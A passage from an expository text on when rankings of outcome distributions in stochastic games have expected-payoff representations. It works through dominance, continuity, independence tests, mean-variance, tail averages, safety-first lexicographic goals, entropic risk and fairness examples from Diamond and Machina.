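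The endless coin needs uncountably many plays, since countably many plays of probability 0 cannot add up to 1. But a ranking can also fail to be an expected payoff when there are only countably many plays. Delbaen, Drapeau and Kupper (2011), in *A von Neumann–Morgenstern Representation Result without Weak Continuity Assumption*, give an example with lotteries over positive numbers, which carries over to waiting times. Let T be the number of times player 1 waits before first trying to cross, and let the score of a distribution be the limit of n² × P(T ≥ n) as n grows. A play with a known finite T scores 0, because P(T ≥ n) is 0 once n exceeds T. Now suppose player 1 waits once and, after n waits, waits again with probability (n/(n + 1))². Multiplying these probabilities gives P(T ≥ n) = 1/n², so the score is 1. Among distributions for which the limit exists and is finite, the score of a mixture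 is the weighted average of the scores of its parts. As with the endless coin, a payoff would have to be the same for every single play, so its expected value could not rank this strategy higher.

Reinforcement learning researchers often avoid the difficulty by applying the theorem to finite runs. Bowling and colleagues compare two strategies by their distributions over the first n steps, and count one as at least as good as the other if it is at least as good for all sufficiently large n. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an infinite run as the limit of the utilities of its first n steps, and note that this limit may not exist. Both approaches leave out rankings like the one by the endless coin, because its special features do not appear after any finite number of steps.

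### Dominance

A payoff cannot prefer the coin to every play that the coin might produce. Dominance conditions state this as a requirement on the ranking. In a strong form:

Suppose μ gives probability 1 to some set of plays. If every play in the set is at least as good as ν, then μ is at least as good as ν. If every play in the set is at most as good as ν, then μ is at most as good as ν.

Every expected payoff satisfies dominance, since an average of numbers that are all at least E_ν[f] is itself at least E_ν[f]. The ranking by the endless-coin score violates it. All plays are equally good under that ranking, so dominance would require the coin to be exactly as good as any single play, but the ranking does not make it so.

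Adding dominance to the four conditions closes the gap when payoffs are bounded. Suppose there are a best play and a worst play, with payoffs 1 and 0, and let f(v) again be the score of getting v for certain. Take a distribution μ that gives probability 0.3 to plays with payoffs between 0.2 and 0.3, and probability 0.7 to plays with payoffs between 0.8 and 0.9. Look first at μ restricted to the lower group. Every play there is at least as good as a 0.2 chance of the best play, with the worst play otherwise, and at most as good as a 0.3 chance. By dominance, the restricted distribution has a score between 0.2 and 0.3. The upper group likewise has a score between 0.8 and 0.9. Since μ is a mixture of the two, its score lies between

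0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62 and 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The expected payoff of μ lies in the same range. Dividing the payoffs into bands of width 0.001 instead of 0.1 shows that the score and the expected payoff are within 0.001 of each other. The bands can be made arbitrarily narrow, so the two are equal. The argument requires the set of plays with payoffs in each band to be measurable, so that it has a probability.

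A weaker form of dominance often suffices. Spinu and Wakker reproduce a theorem from Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) that requires dominance only when ν is a single outcome. The theorem covers distributions with ordinary, countably additive probabilities and adds a second condition for unbounded payoffs.

Some goals depend only on one number per play, such as its long-run average. Suppose a ranking of all distributions over an interval of numbers meets the four conditions. Suppose it also ranks a distribution μ at least as high as ν whenever, for every level, μ gives at least as high a chance as ν of exceeding it. Delbaen and colleagues prove that some bounded payoff then expresses the ranking and never decreases as the number rises. The payoff may jump, for instance from 0 for negative averages to 1 for averages from 0 to 1, and to 2 for anything higher.

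The theorem applies only to rankings defined for all distributions, so it does not cover the waiting-time score, which exists only for some. That score also favours distributions with higher chances of exceeding each level, because larger values of P(T ≥ n) can only raise its limit, but no expected payoff represents it.

### Weak continuity

Another way to close the gap is to demand a stronger kind of continuity. Two colour sequences are close if they share a long opening, and a payoff is continuous if close sequences have close payoffs. Distributions μ₁, μ₂, … converge weakly to μ if the expected value of every bounded continuous payoff converges to its expected value under μ. With finitely many colours, this happens exactly when the probability of every finite opening converges to its probability under μ. A ranking is weakly continuous if any comparison that holds along weakly convergent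 sequences of distributions also holds between their limits.

The endless coin violates this condition as well. Let μₙ be the distribution from tossing the coin n times and then playing 0 forever. Only 2ⁿ plays can occur, each with positive probability, so μₙ scores 0 and is as good as any single play. As n grows, μₙ converges weakly to the endless coin, which is strictly better than every μₙ.

Jean-Michel Grandmont proved the main theorem on weak continuity in 1972. As Hosoya states it, for a large class of outcome spaces that includes colour sequences, a total and transitive ranking is independent and weakly continuous exactly when some bounded continuous payoff expresses it. Grandmont's proof first uses a theorem of Debreu to find a continuous score, then the result of Herstein and Milnor to find one that also averages over mixtures. It then uses a general fact about linear functions to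 write this score as an expectation.

For finitely many colours, the last step has a more direct proof. If we cut each play off after n steps and continue with colour 0 for ever, the resulting distribution uses finitely many plays, so its score equals its expected payoff. As n grows, the score and the expected payoff both converge to their values for the original distribution, so those values are also equal.

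This theorem excludes many goals in verification, even though they have payoffs. Suppose player 1 wants c to appear, and let vₙ consist of n zeros followed by c for ever. Every vₙ contains c, so it has payoff 1 and is as good as v₁. But the sequences vₙ converge to 0, 0, 0, …, which never contains c, so it has payoff 0 and is worse. The goal "c appears" therefore violates weak continuity, although maximising its probability is an expected payoff and meets the four conditions and dominance. The goal "c appears within the first 100 steps" is weakly continuous, because later colours don't affect it.

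Discounted sums are continuous too. With colours between 0 and 2 and a discount factor of 1/2, if two sequences agree on their first ten colours, their discounted sums differ by at most 4/2¹⁰, or about 0.004. The long-run average is not continuous, because changing a finite opening doesn't affect it. Take two sequences v and w with different averages, and replace everything after the first n colours of v with w. The result gets closer to v as n grows but always has the average of w. For the same reason, the parity condition is not continuous, and neither is any other non-constant payoff that depends only on what happens in the long run.

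Delbaen and colleagues object that weak continuity is primarily a technical condition with little appeal as a rule for choosing well. Spinu and Wakker add that continuity conditions are hard to test by observation once other conditions on preferences are in place. For stochastic games, a more concrete reason to prefer dominance is that it allows every bounded payoff, including the indicators and long-run averages that much of the field studies, while weak continuity allows little beyond discounted sums and goals with a deadline.

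Hosoya notes that Grandmont's theorem excludes standard utilities for money, such as the square root and the logarithm, because they are unbounded. This limitation matters less here. If there are finitely many colours, the infinite colour sequences form a compact space, so every continuous payoff on them is bounded.

### Unbounded payoffs

Suppose player 1 in the two-state arena tosses a fair coin at every visit to s to decide whether to wait or try to cross. Let the payoff be 2ᵀ, where T is again the number of waits before the first attempt to cross, and let it be 0 if player 1 never tries. The probability that T = n is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so each value of n contributes 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ = 1/2 to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite. This is a version of the St Petersburg game, which Bernoulli discussed in 1738.

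Treating infinity as one more value violates two of the conditions, independence and continuity. "Wait twice, then cross" has payoff 4, and "wait once, then cross" has payoff 2. Independence requires the first to remain better when each is mixed equally with the fair-coin strategy, but both mixtures have infinite expectations and so rank equally. Continuity requires some mixture of the fair-coin strategy with "cross at once", which has payoff 1, to be worse than "wait once, then cross". No such mixture exists, because giving the fair-coin strategy any positive probability makes the expectation infinite.

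The expectation may also fail to exist. If the payoff is 2ᵀ for even T and −2ᵀ for odd T, the fair-coin strategy has no expected payoff, because the positive terms add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity. The ranking is then no longer total.

If the ranking covers all distributions over plays, any payoff that is unbounded above also has an infinite expectation under some distribution. For each k there is a play vₖ with a payoff of at least 2ᵏ, so the distribution that gives each vₖ probability 1/2ᵏ has an expected payoff of at least 1 + 1 + 1 + …. A similar argument applies to payoffs that are unbounded below, so a payoff has a finite expectation under every distribution only if it is bounded. The indicator of an event is always bounded, as are discounted sums and long-run averages of colours from a bounded range, but a total reward that can grow without limit is not.

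Unbounded payoffs remain possible if the ranking covers fewer distributions. Fishburn gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a ranking of such a restricted set to have a payoff with finite expectations. For countably additive probabilities, Spinu and Wakker state the additional requirement as a rule about cutting off the best outcomes. If μ is better than some ν with finitely many outcomes, there must be an outcome x such that μ, restricted to outcomes no better than x, is still at least as good as ν. A matching rule applies to cutting off the worst outcomes. Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993) uses a related condition, truncation-continuity, to remove the assumption of bounded utility from several classical theorems.

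Dominance cannot replace this rule. Suppose we score a distribution over waiting times T by the expected value of T plus the limit of n² × P(T ≥ n). A play with T = 2 scores 2. The strategy with P(T ≥ n) = 1/n² has an expected waiting time of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, and the limit adds 1, so it scores about 2.64. This ranking meets the four conditions. It also meets dominance, because the limit is 0 whenever T has an upper bound and never lowers a score. But if we cut off all waiting times above any chosen level, the limit becomes 0 and the strategy scores less than 2. It then ranks below the play with T = 2 instead of above it, so the rule fails. No expected payoff expresses this ranking. The scores of single plays would require the payoff to be T, up to scale and shift, but T has a lower expectation under the strategy than on the play with T = 2.

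A simple way to restrict the set is to choose in advance how fast payoffs may grow. Delbaen and colleagues do this for outcomes on an interval with a gauge function ψ, which is continuous and never below 1. They keep only the distributions under which ψ has a finite expectation. Their result for monotone rankings then holds again, with payoffs whose absolute value stays below some constant multiple of ψ. For waiting times, the gauge 2ᵀ excludes the fair-coin strategy but allows one that waits with probability 1/3 at every visit, since the expected value of 2ᵀ is then 2/3 × (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …) = 2.

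## Finding the condition a goal breaks

If no payoff expresses a goal, the goal breaks one of the four conditions. When there are infinitely many plays, it may instead break dominance or the rule on cutting off extreme outcomes. A small counterexample is usually enough to find out which. Most of the examples below label plays by their reward, so "an even chance of 0 or 2" means a play with reward 0 and a play with reward 2, each with probability 1/2.

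Two tests find most failures of independence:

- The tie test: if A and B are equally good, every mixture of them must be as good as either. This follows from independence with B itself as the third distribution, because mixing B with B leaves B unchanged. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, call this requirement Buridan's axiom.
- The dilution test: mixing A and B with the same third distribution C, in the same proportion, must not create or break a tie or reverse a preference.

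The exact-half goal fails the tie test because "always wait" and "always cross" are equally bad, but an equal mixture of them meets the goal. Bouyer and colleagues cover both tests with a single property, which they call "mixing is useless". Under this property, replacing parts of a mixture with parts at least as good never makes the mixture worse. Every ranking by expected payoff has this property, even for mixtures of countably many parts, but the exact-half goal does not. For example, take an equal mixture of a distribution where c has probability 0 and one where it has probability 1. Improving the first part from 0 to 1/2 raises the probability of c in the mixture from 1/2 to 3/4, so the mixture no longer meets the goal.

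### Pass marks and quantiles

Suppose a distribution passes if c appears with probability at least 0.9. Let A give c probability 1 and B give it probability 0.9, so that both pass. Replacing 5% of each with a play that lacks c lowers the probability of c to 0.95 for A and to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 for B. Now only A passes, so the goal breaks independence.

The tie test does not detect this failure. A mixture of two distributions gives c a probability between theirs, so if both give c at least 0.9, the mixture does too, and if both give it less than 0.9, so does the mixture. Continuity also holds, but trivially, because with only two grades there are never three distributions A, B and C with A better than B and B better than C.

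A threshold on each play, such as the commuter's deadline, causes no such trouble.

Quantiles, known in finance as value at risk, behave similarly. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) proves that they pass the tie test, but they fail the dilution test. The median, for example, is the smallest reward x such that the chance of getting at most x is at least 1/2. A sure 1 has median 1, and so does a gamble that gives 0 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6. If we replace 20% of each with a sure 0, the chance of 0 becomes 0.2 for the first and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.52 for the second, so the medians are now 1 and 0.

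Each distribution over three plays is a point in a triangle, and if the score is smooth, equally good points form curves. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) contrasts independence with a weaker condition called betweenness, which requires these curves to be straight lines. Independence also requires the lines to be parallel. The tie test can detect only curves that bend, so it misses straight lines that aren't parallel.

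Reward per unit of time, measured as expected reward divided by expected time, gives straight lines that are not parallel. A play with reward 1 and time 1 ties with a play with reward 10 and time 10, and any mixture of the two also has a ratio of 1. But mixing each equally with a play that takes time 1 and earns nothing gives ratios of 0.5/1 = 0.5 for the short play and 5/5.5, or about 0.91, for the long one. The long play's ratio falls less because the unrewarded time is a smaller share of the mixture's expected time.

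### Variance and the tail average

A cautious player might score a distribution by its mean reward minus its variance. A sure 0 scores 0. An even chance of 0 or 2 has mean 1 and variance 1, so it also scores 0. An equal mixture of the two gives 0 with probability 3/4 and 2 with probability 1/4, so its mean is 1/2 and its variance is 3/4. The goal fails the tie test because this mixture scores −1/4 instead of 0.

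The loss comes from the variance. As Johnstone and Lindley show, if A has share t in a mixture with B, the variance of the mixture is

t × Var(A) + (1 − t) × Var(B) + t(1 − t) × (mean of A − mean of B)².

The last term is the extra uncertainty about which part the player will get. Here it equals 1/4 × 1² = 1/4, which is the drop in the score. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the expected reward and the expected squared reward are linear. The variance is not linear, because it subtracts the square of the expected reward.

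A payoff can subtract the squared reward instead. For a reward of x, the payoff 2ax − x² has an expected value of 2a × mean − mean² − variance, so it depends only on the mean and the variance. Johnstone and Lindley explain that only quadratic payoffs have this property. But this payoff falls as x rises above a, so a player would prefer a reward of a to any larger one.

Scores based on mean and variance have a related defect, which the insurance theorist Karl Borch pointed out in 1969. In Johnstone and Lindley's version, one lottery ticket pays 25 or −5 with equal chances, and another pays 45 or −5 with equal chances. The means are 10 and 20, and the variances are 225 and 625. Subtracting one fortieth of the variance from the mean gives both tickets a score of 4.375, although the second never pays less and pays 20 more half the time. The score in the example with 0 and 2 has the same defect,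 since the mixture that scores −1/4 never pays less than the sure 0.

The tail average, also called conditional value at risk, ignores good luck altogether. Let the score be the mean of the worst half of outcomes. A sure 0 scores 0, and so does an even chance of 0 or 4, whose worst half consists entirely of zeros. Now mix each equally with a sure 4:

| Original | After mixing with a sure 4 | Worst half | Score |
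|---|---|---|---|
| sure 0 | 0 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/2 | all 0 | 0 |
| even chance of 0 or 4 | 0 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 3/4 | half 0, half 4 | 2 |

The tie is gone, so independence fails. This pair still passes the tie test, because the mixture of the two has a worst half of zeros, but one pair passing doesn't show that every pair will. For example, a sure 1 ties with a gamble that gives 0 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 3/4, since the worst half of the gamble averages 1. Their equal mixture gives 0 with probability 1/8, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 3/8. Its worst half is one quarter zeros and three quarters ones, so it scores only 3/4 and this pair fails the test.

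A formula in *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions* (2009) helps explain both failures. The variance is the smallest expected value of (x − η)² over all numbers η, and the tail average has a similar formula. Mean minus variance is therefore the largest expected value of x − (x − η)² over all η. Each fixed η gives an ordinary payoff, but the best η depends on the distribution. It is 0 for the sure 0 and 1 for the even chance of 0 or 2. Their mixture has to use a single η for both parts, and the best choice, 1/2, gives each part −1/4.

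For the same reason, a mixture of strategies never scores above the weighted average of their scores on either criterion. A player therefore gains nothing by tossing a coin before the game to choose between strategies, whereas such a toss can be enough to achieve the exact-half goal. This fits a result in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (2022) that, when weights are non-negative, some deterministic strategy maximises the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

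That strategy may still have to track the weight accumulated so far, because the same extra reward can bring an unlucky play closer to the mean and push a lucky play further from it. The ordinary method of solving for the best continuation from each state therefore fails. Deciding whether a strategy can reach a given score is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that maximising the mean under a limit on the variance is already NP-hard over a finite number of steps.

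### The upper limit of expected averages

The step-based long-run average, Gimbert and Zielonka's example of a ranking without a payoff, scores a distribution by the upper limit of its expected averages. Let v be a sequence that alternates blocks of 0s and 1s, each block much longer than everything before it, as in the earlier coin-toss example. Its running average swings between values close to 0 and 1, so v scores 1. The complement of v, with 0 and 1 exchanged, also scores 1. Their equal mixture has an expected reward of 1/2 at every step, so its expected average is always 1/2. The mixture therefore scores 1/2, lower than the two sequences that tie at 1, so the ranking fails the tie test.

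The two sequences peak at different times, so the mixture averages one's peak with the other's trough. Under the lower limit, each sequence scores 0 and the mixture scores 1/2, so mixing raises the score. Both failures require running averages that don't converge. If rewards are bounded and their running averages converge with probability 1, the upper limit of the expected averages equals the expected long-run average, which is the expectation of a payoff.

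### Safety first, then reward

A lexicographic goal compares distributions by one criterion and uses a second only to break ties. Suppose a driver wants to minimise the probability of a crash and, among equally safe options, maximise expected reward. Parking and taking a slow road are both safe, but parking earns 0 and the slow road earns 4.

This ranking satisfies independence because mixing two distributions with the same third one doesn't change their order. Mixing shrinks the difference between their crash probabilities by a fixed factor. If their crash probabilities are equal, it shrinks the difference between their expected rewards by the same factor.

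The goal breaks continuity. The slow road is better than parking, and parking is better than a crash, so continuity would require some mixture of the slow road and a crash to be better than parking. But every such mixture carries a positive risk of a crash, which makes it worse than parking.

Unlike the exact-half goal, which at least has a grade for each distribution, this goal cannot be captured by any real-valued score, however strange. For each crash probability q between 0 and 1, consider two distributions:

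- P(q) is a crash with probability q and parking otherwise.
- S(q) is a crash with probability q and the slow road otherwise.

S(q) is better than P(q), so its score must be higher, which leaves a gap between the two scores. If r is greater than q, both P(r) and S(r) are worse than P(q), so the gap for r lies below the gap for q and the two do not overlap. As with the ranking that broke ties between long-run averages, the real line cannot contain uncountably many separate gaps.

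A list of expected payoffs can express some goals that a single expected payoff cannot. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that independence, totality and transitivity are enough for a vector-valued utility. When there are finitely many plays, each play gets a finite list of numbers. To compare two distributions over plays, the player averages each entry under each distribution and prefers the distribution with the higher average at the first entry where they differ. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is the case with one entry. Rescaling an entry by a positive factor, or adding a multiple of an earlier entry to a later one, doesn't change the ranking.

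Hausner's theorem does not determine how many entries a goal needs. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give conditions under which two are enough. Under their "Safety First" axiom, any positive chance of one particular unsafe outcome makes a distribution worse than every safe one. Continuity needs to hold only among safe distributions. A safe outcome with ordinary utility u gets the pair (0, u), and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). When these pairs are averaged over a distribution, the first entry is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome, and the second is the sum of the safe outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

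Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to sequences of events by adding the condition that past events never change how possible continuations are ranked. Suppose the next event is safe and has reward 3, and the continuation has the pair (−0.1, 5). Without discounting, the whole sequence has the pair (−0.1, 0.9 × 3 + 5) = (−0.1, 7.7). The reward of 3 counts only with probability 0.9, because an unsafe ending sets the second entry to 0 whatever came before.

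### When a large penalty is enough

Designers often replace "safety first" with a single payoff, the reward minus a large penalty M for a crash. This payoff cannot reproduce the whole ranking, but it can have the same optimal strategies as "safety first" in a given arena.

Suppose the driver also has a fast road with expected reward 10 and a crash probability of 0.01. With a crash penalty of M, the slow road has the higher expected payoff when 4 > 10 − 0.01 × M, or M > 600. If the crash probability were 0.001, M would have to exceed 6,000. No single penalty works for all arenas, because for any M, the fast road has the higher expected payoff if its crash probability is low enough.

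In general, suppose player 1 chooses among finitely many strategies. Let D be the difference between the highest and lowest expected rewards, and let δ be the difference between the lowest crash probability and the next lowest. Compared with the safest strategies, a riskier one gains at most D in expected reward and loses at least M × δ in expected penalties. So if M > D/δ, the optimal strategies are, among the safest, those with the highest expected reward. For the three driving options, D = 10 and δ = 0.01, so any penalty above 1,000 is enough. Choosing between the strategies at random does not change this, since it only averages their expected payoffs.

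A finite arena usually allows infinitely many strategies, but often only finitely many matter. Suppose one player collects two kinds of reward, one for safety and one for everything else, and discounts both by the same factor. From a given starting state, any strategy's expected totals are a weighted average of the expected totals of finitely many pure memoryless strategies, so a large enough weight on safety works for all strategies. Shakerinava and colleagues also note that a single reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed.

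The argument fails when risk can shrink gradually, because then there is no gap δ. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with a path to a target past an unsafe region, where the risk is the share of the path inside the region. The lexicographic solution goes all the way around the region, while the penalised solution cuts through it to save distance.

Even when the penalty gives the right optimum, it misranks some other distributions. With M = 1,000, the fast road is worth 10 − 10 = 0. Taking it with probability 0.001 and the slow road otherwise is worth 3.996, while parking is worth 0. But the safety-first driver prefers to park, because the mixture has a crash probability of 0.00001. A larger M only moves the error to mixtures that use the fast road even less often.

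### Overtaking

The overtaking criterion, which compares running sums of expected rewards, breaks totality even when no reward is negative. Consider two loops, one with rewards 0, 1, 1, 0 and the other with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, both repeated for ever:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum for 0, 1, 1, 0, … | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum for 1, 0, 0, 1, … | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

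Each loop is ahead once in every four steps, so the criterion ranks neither above the other.

Calling such pairs ties would break transitivity instead. Raising the very first reward of the second loop from 1 to 1.5 gives a new sequence that is always ahead of the old one by 0.5, so it is strictly better. But the new sequence still falls behind the first loop by 0.5 at steps 3, 7, 11 and so on. The first loop would therefore tie with both sequences, even though one is strictly better than the other.

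Ranking the missing pairs would not produce a payoff either, because overtaking also breaks continuity. A reward of 1 at every step is better than a single reward of 1, which is better than nothing. If a mixture gives the endless rewards with probability t and nothing otherwise, its expected sum after n steps is t × n, which eventually exceeds 1 for every positive t. So no mixture with positive t is worse than the single reward.

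### Non-linear scores that have payoffs

A score can bend under mixing and still produce a ranking with a payoff. The most useful example is entropic risk. For a reward X, a base b > 1 and a degree of risk aversion γ > 0, the score is

−(1/γ) × log_b E[b^(−γX)].

With b = 2 and γ = 1 this is −log₂ E[2^(−X)]. A sure 0 scores 0 and a sure 2 scores 2, but their equal mixture scores −log₂(0.625), or about 0.68, which is below the average of 1. This does not violate independence, because independence concerns only how distributions are ranked, not their scores. The score rises exactly when E[2^(−X)] falls, so ranking distributions by the expected value of the payoff −2^(−X) gives the same order.

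The tie test confirms this. A sure 1 has E[2^(−X)] = 1/2. So does a gamble that gives 0 with probability 1/3 and 2 with probability 2/3, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2. Every mixture of the two also has the value 1/2, so it ties with both.

Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) study this goal for nonnegative total rewards in *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games*. For small γ and the natural base e, entropic risk is close to the mean minus γ/2 times the variance, so it captures much of what a mean-variance player wants. Its remaining terms give it two properties that the mean-variance goal lacks: an expected payoff can express it, and more reward is never worse.

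The payoff −2^(−X) also stays between −1 and 0, even when rewards are unbounded. In one of Baier and colleagues' examples, a risky action gives a total reward of 2 or infinity with equal probability, and a safe action always gives 6. The risky action has infinite expected reward, but its entropic risk score is only −log₂(1/2 × 1/4) = 3, while the safe action scores 6.

Baier and colleagues turn the game into one where each reward r ends the play with probability 1 − 2^(−r). A play with total reward X then survives with probability 2^(−X), so maximising the score means minimising the chance of survival. This is a reachability game, so both players have optimal strategies that are pure and memoryless. Rewards already collected multiply the survival chance of every continuation by the same factor, so they do not affect the best choice.

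Small changes to entropic risk can undo these properties:

- Discounting the rewards before taking the exponential keeps the payoff but can make optimal strategies depend on time. With a discount factor of 1/2, rewards n steps later enter the exponent with weight 1/2ⁿ, so the player becomes less and less averse to risk.
- Averaging the scores for two degrees of risk aversion breaks independence. *Monotone additive statistics* considers such averages in general and shows that independence holds only when all the weight is on a single degree. For example, take the average of the mean and the base-2 score. An even chance of 0 or 10 scores about 3, the same as a sure 3, but their equal mixture scores about 2.84.
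- Applying entropic risk afresh at every step and discounting the result gives yet another criterion, as *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) notes. This nested version does not even rank distributions over colour sequences. Suppose the first two rewards are 0, the third is 0 or 4 with equal chances, and all later ones are 0. With a discount factor of 1/2, the nested score is about 0.34 if chance decides the third reward at the first step, and about 0.23 if it decides at the second. The distribution over colour sequences is the same in both cases.

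The probability that a discounted sum is non-negative is also an expected payoff, where the payoff is 1 if the sum is non-negative and 0 otherwise. But strategies for this goal can be complicated. In an arena that Bouyer and colleagues construct, chance first produces colour 1 either n times or m times, with n smaller than m. Player 1 then chooses action a, which wins with probability 1/2 in both cases, or action b, which loses after n ones and wins after m. A player who remembers the number chooses a after n and b after m, and wins with probability 3/4. A player who cannot tell the cases apart wins with probability 1/2, however they mix a and b.

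An automaton that reads only colours and has finitely many states cannot distinguish some pair of numbers n and m, so no single such automaton is enough for all arenas. Therefore, a goal's need for memory does not show that no expected payoff can express it.

### A checklist

The quickest checks come first below. A counterexample counts only if the ranking has to cover every distribution in it. If players can toss a coin before the game, the ranking has to cover all mixtures of the distributions they can produce, but in a deterministic arena with pure strategies there may be no mixtures.

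1. Check that the goal depends only on the distribution over colour sequences. If two situations with the same distribution can have different scores, as with nested entropic risk, add the missing information to the colours or restate the goal.
2. Look for a payoff. If the score is the expected value of some function of the play, or always rises with that expected value, the function is the payoff and the search is over. A score that sometimes falls as the expected value rises, or stays flat, does not qualify.
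3. Test totality on plays that keep overtaking each other. If the goal treats them as tied, improve one of them slightly and check that transitivity still holds.
4. Apply the tie test. Choose equally good distributions that differ as much as possible in other ways, such as a sure reward and a gamble, or two sequences that peak at different times.
5. Apply the dilution test, even if every tie survived. Use the best or worst play as the third distribution, and try small shares as well as equal ones. For a pass mark, start with one distribution exactly on the mark and another well above it.
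6. Test continuity with extreme outcomes. Mix a tiny chance of the worst play into a good distribution, and a tiny chance of the best play into a bad one. If even the smallest chance outweighs everything else, try a vector of utilities, or a large penalty if the arena is fixed.
7. If no counterexample turns up, try to prove the four conditions and build the payoff from gambles between two reference plays. With infinitely many plays, also compare distributions with the single plays they can produce, to test dominance. If the payoff is unbounded, check that its expectations are finite and that cutting off extreme outcomes does not upset the ranking.

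## Whether to keep a goal that breaks independence

Someone whose goal breaks independence can either revise it or keep it and accept that the right move may depend on a branch that the play never took.

Suppose a fair coin decides between two states. Heads leads to a state where player 1 has nothing to choose. Tails leads to a state where player 1 chooses once between showing colour c for ever and never showing it. Now compare two arenas that differ only in whether the branch after heads shows c. The probability that c appears is:

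| | Player 1 shows c after tails | Player 1 does not show c after tails |
|---|---|---|
| The heads branch shows c | 1 | 1/2 |
| The heads branch lacks c | 1/2 | 0 |

Under the exact-half goal, player 1 must show c if and only if the heads branch does not. But player 1 chooses only after the coin has landed tails, when the colours so far and the possible continuations are the same in both arenas. The arenas differ only in what would have happened after heads.

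A biased coin can make a randomised choice necessary. If player 1 needs c to appear with probability exactly 0.5, and heads has probability 0.3 and its branch shows c, then player 1 must show c after tails with probability 2/7, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5. If the heads branch lacks c, the required probability is 5/7. If heads instead has probability 0.6 and its branch shows c, the probability of c is at least 0.6, so player 1 cannot meet the target and all of player 1's choices are equally bad.

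Pass marks have the same effect. In the earlier example with a pass mark of 0.9, an option that gave c probability 0.9 failed when a play without c replaced 5% of it. If a play with c replaces that 5% instead, the option passes, because the probability of c is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.905. So whether player 1 may choose this option after a chance move depends on whether the play on the other branch would have contained c.

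### Why this never happens with a payoff

Let f be a payoff with finite expectations, and take a history that the play reaches with probability p > 0. Suppose two strategies of player 1 differ only in what they do after this history. The expected payoff of each is

p × (expected payoff of plays that begin with the history) + (1 − p) × (expected payoff of all other plays).

The two strategies behave identically until the history occurs and on every play that avoids it, so they have the same p and the same second term. The better strategy is therefore the one with the higher expected payoff among plays that begin with the history. Changing the other branches changes the second term by the same amount for both strategies, so their order stays the same.

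A payoff can still depend on what has happened in the current play. If the payoff is 1 when c appears exactly once and 0 otherwise, the player should make c appear if it hasn't yet, and avoid it after that. Once the history is given, though, events on other branches make no difference to what the player should do.

Conversely, every failure of independence can make the best choice depend on branches that were not taken. Suppose A is better than B, but B mixed with C is better than A mixed with C in the same proportion. We can place the choice between A and B after a chance move that otherwise leads to C. If the chance move's own colour doesn't matter, the player should choose A when the choice stands alone and B when it follows the chance move. The safety-first ranking avoids this problem because it breaks continuity but keeps independence.

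### Diamond's coin and Machina's mother

The best-known argument for keeping such goals is about fairness. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society all rank lotteries by expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society's ranking should not have to satisfy independence.

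*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) restates Diamond's example. A government can give an indivisible good to either of two identical people, A and B, and is indifferent between them. Independence then implies that tossing a fair coin to decide is just as good as giving it to A. Many people would prefer the toss because it gives both a fair chance. Diamond's government shares this preference, so it fails the tie test from the checklist.

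Epstein and Segal mention an older argument for drawing lots. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, both because it was the fairest method and because it guarded against partiality. These reasons are separate, since a guard against partiality is useful because of the decisions it prevents, while in Diamond's argument the chance itself has value.

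Epstein and Segal replace independence with two other conditions on society's ranking of lotteries. The first, which is weaker than independence, requires that if two lotteries are equally good for society, mixing them in proportions t and 1 − t is as good as mixing them in the opposite proportions. The second, which contradicts independence, requires that if two lotteries are equally good for society but some people prefer one and some the other, an equal mixture is strictly better than either. With continuity and respect for unanimous preferences, these conditions imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of individual utilities.

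One such function multiplies the two people's expected utilities. If A receives the good with probability p, and it has utility 1 for either person, welfare is p × (1 − p). This equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so the function ranks lotteries by how close p is to one half. Diamond's example supports this preference for equal chances, but it gives no reason to rank a probability of 0.49 as low as 0, as the exact-half goal does.

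Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, retells the example with a mother who has one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. After the toss, the loser asks for another. The mother seems to have no answer, because she again faces a choice between giving the treat to a particular child and tossing a coin, and she prefers tossing.

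But a second toss would undo the fairness of the first. If only one of the two results leads to another toss, the child who loses on that result has an overall chance of 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and the other child has 1/4, as Bradley and Stefánsson calculate for a similar case in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. If the loser could demand a new toss after every defeat, that child's chance would be 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The mother must therefore refuse, on the grounds that the loser could have won the first toss.

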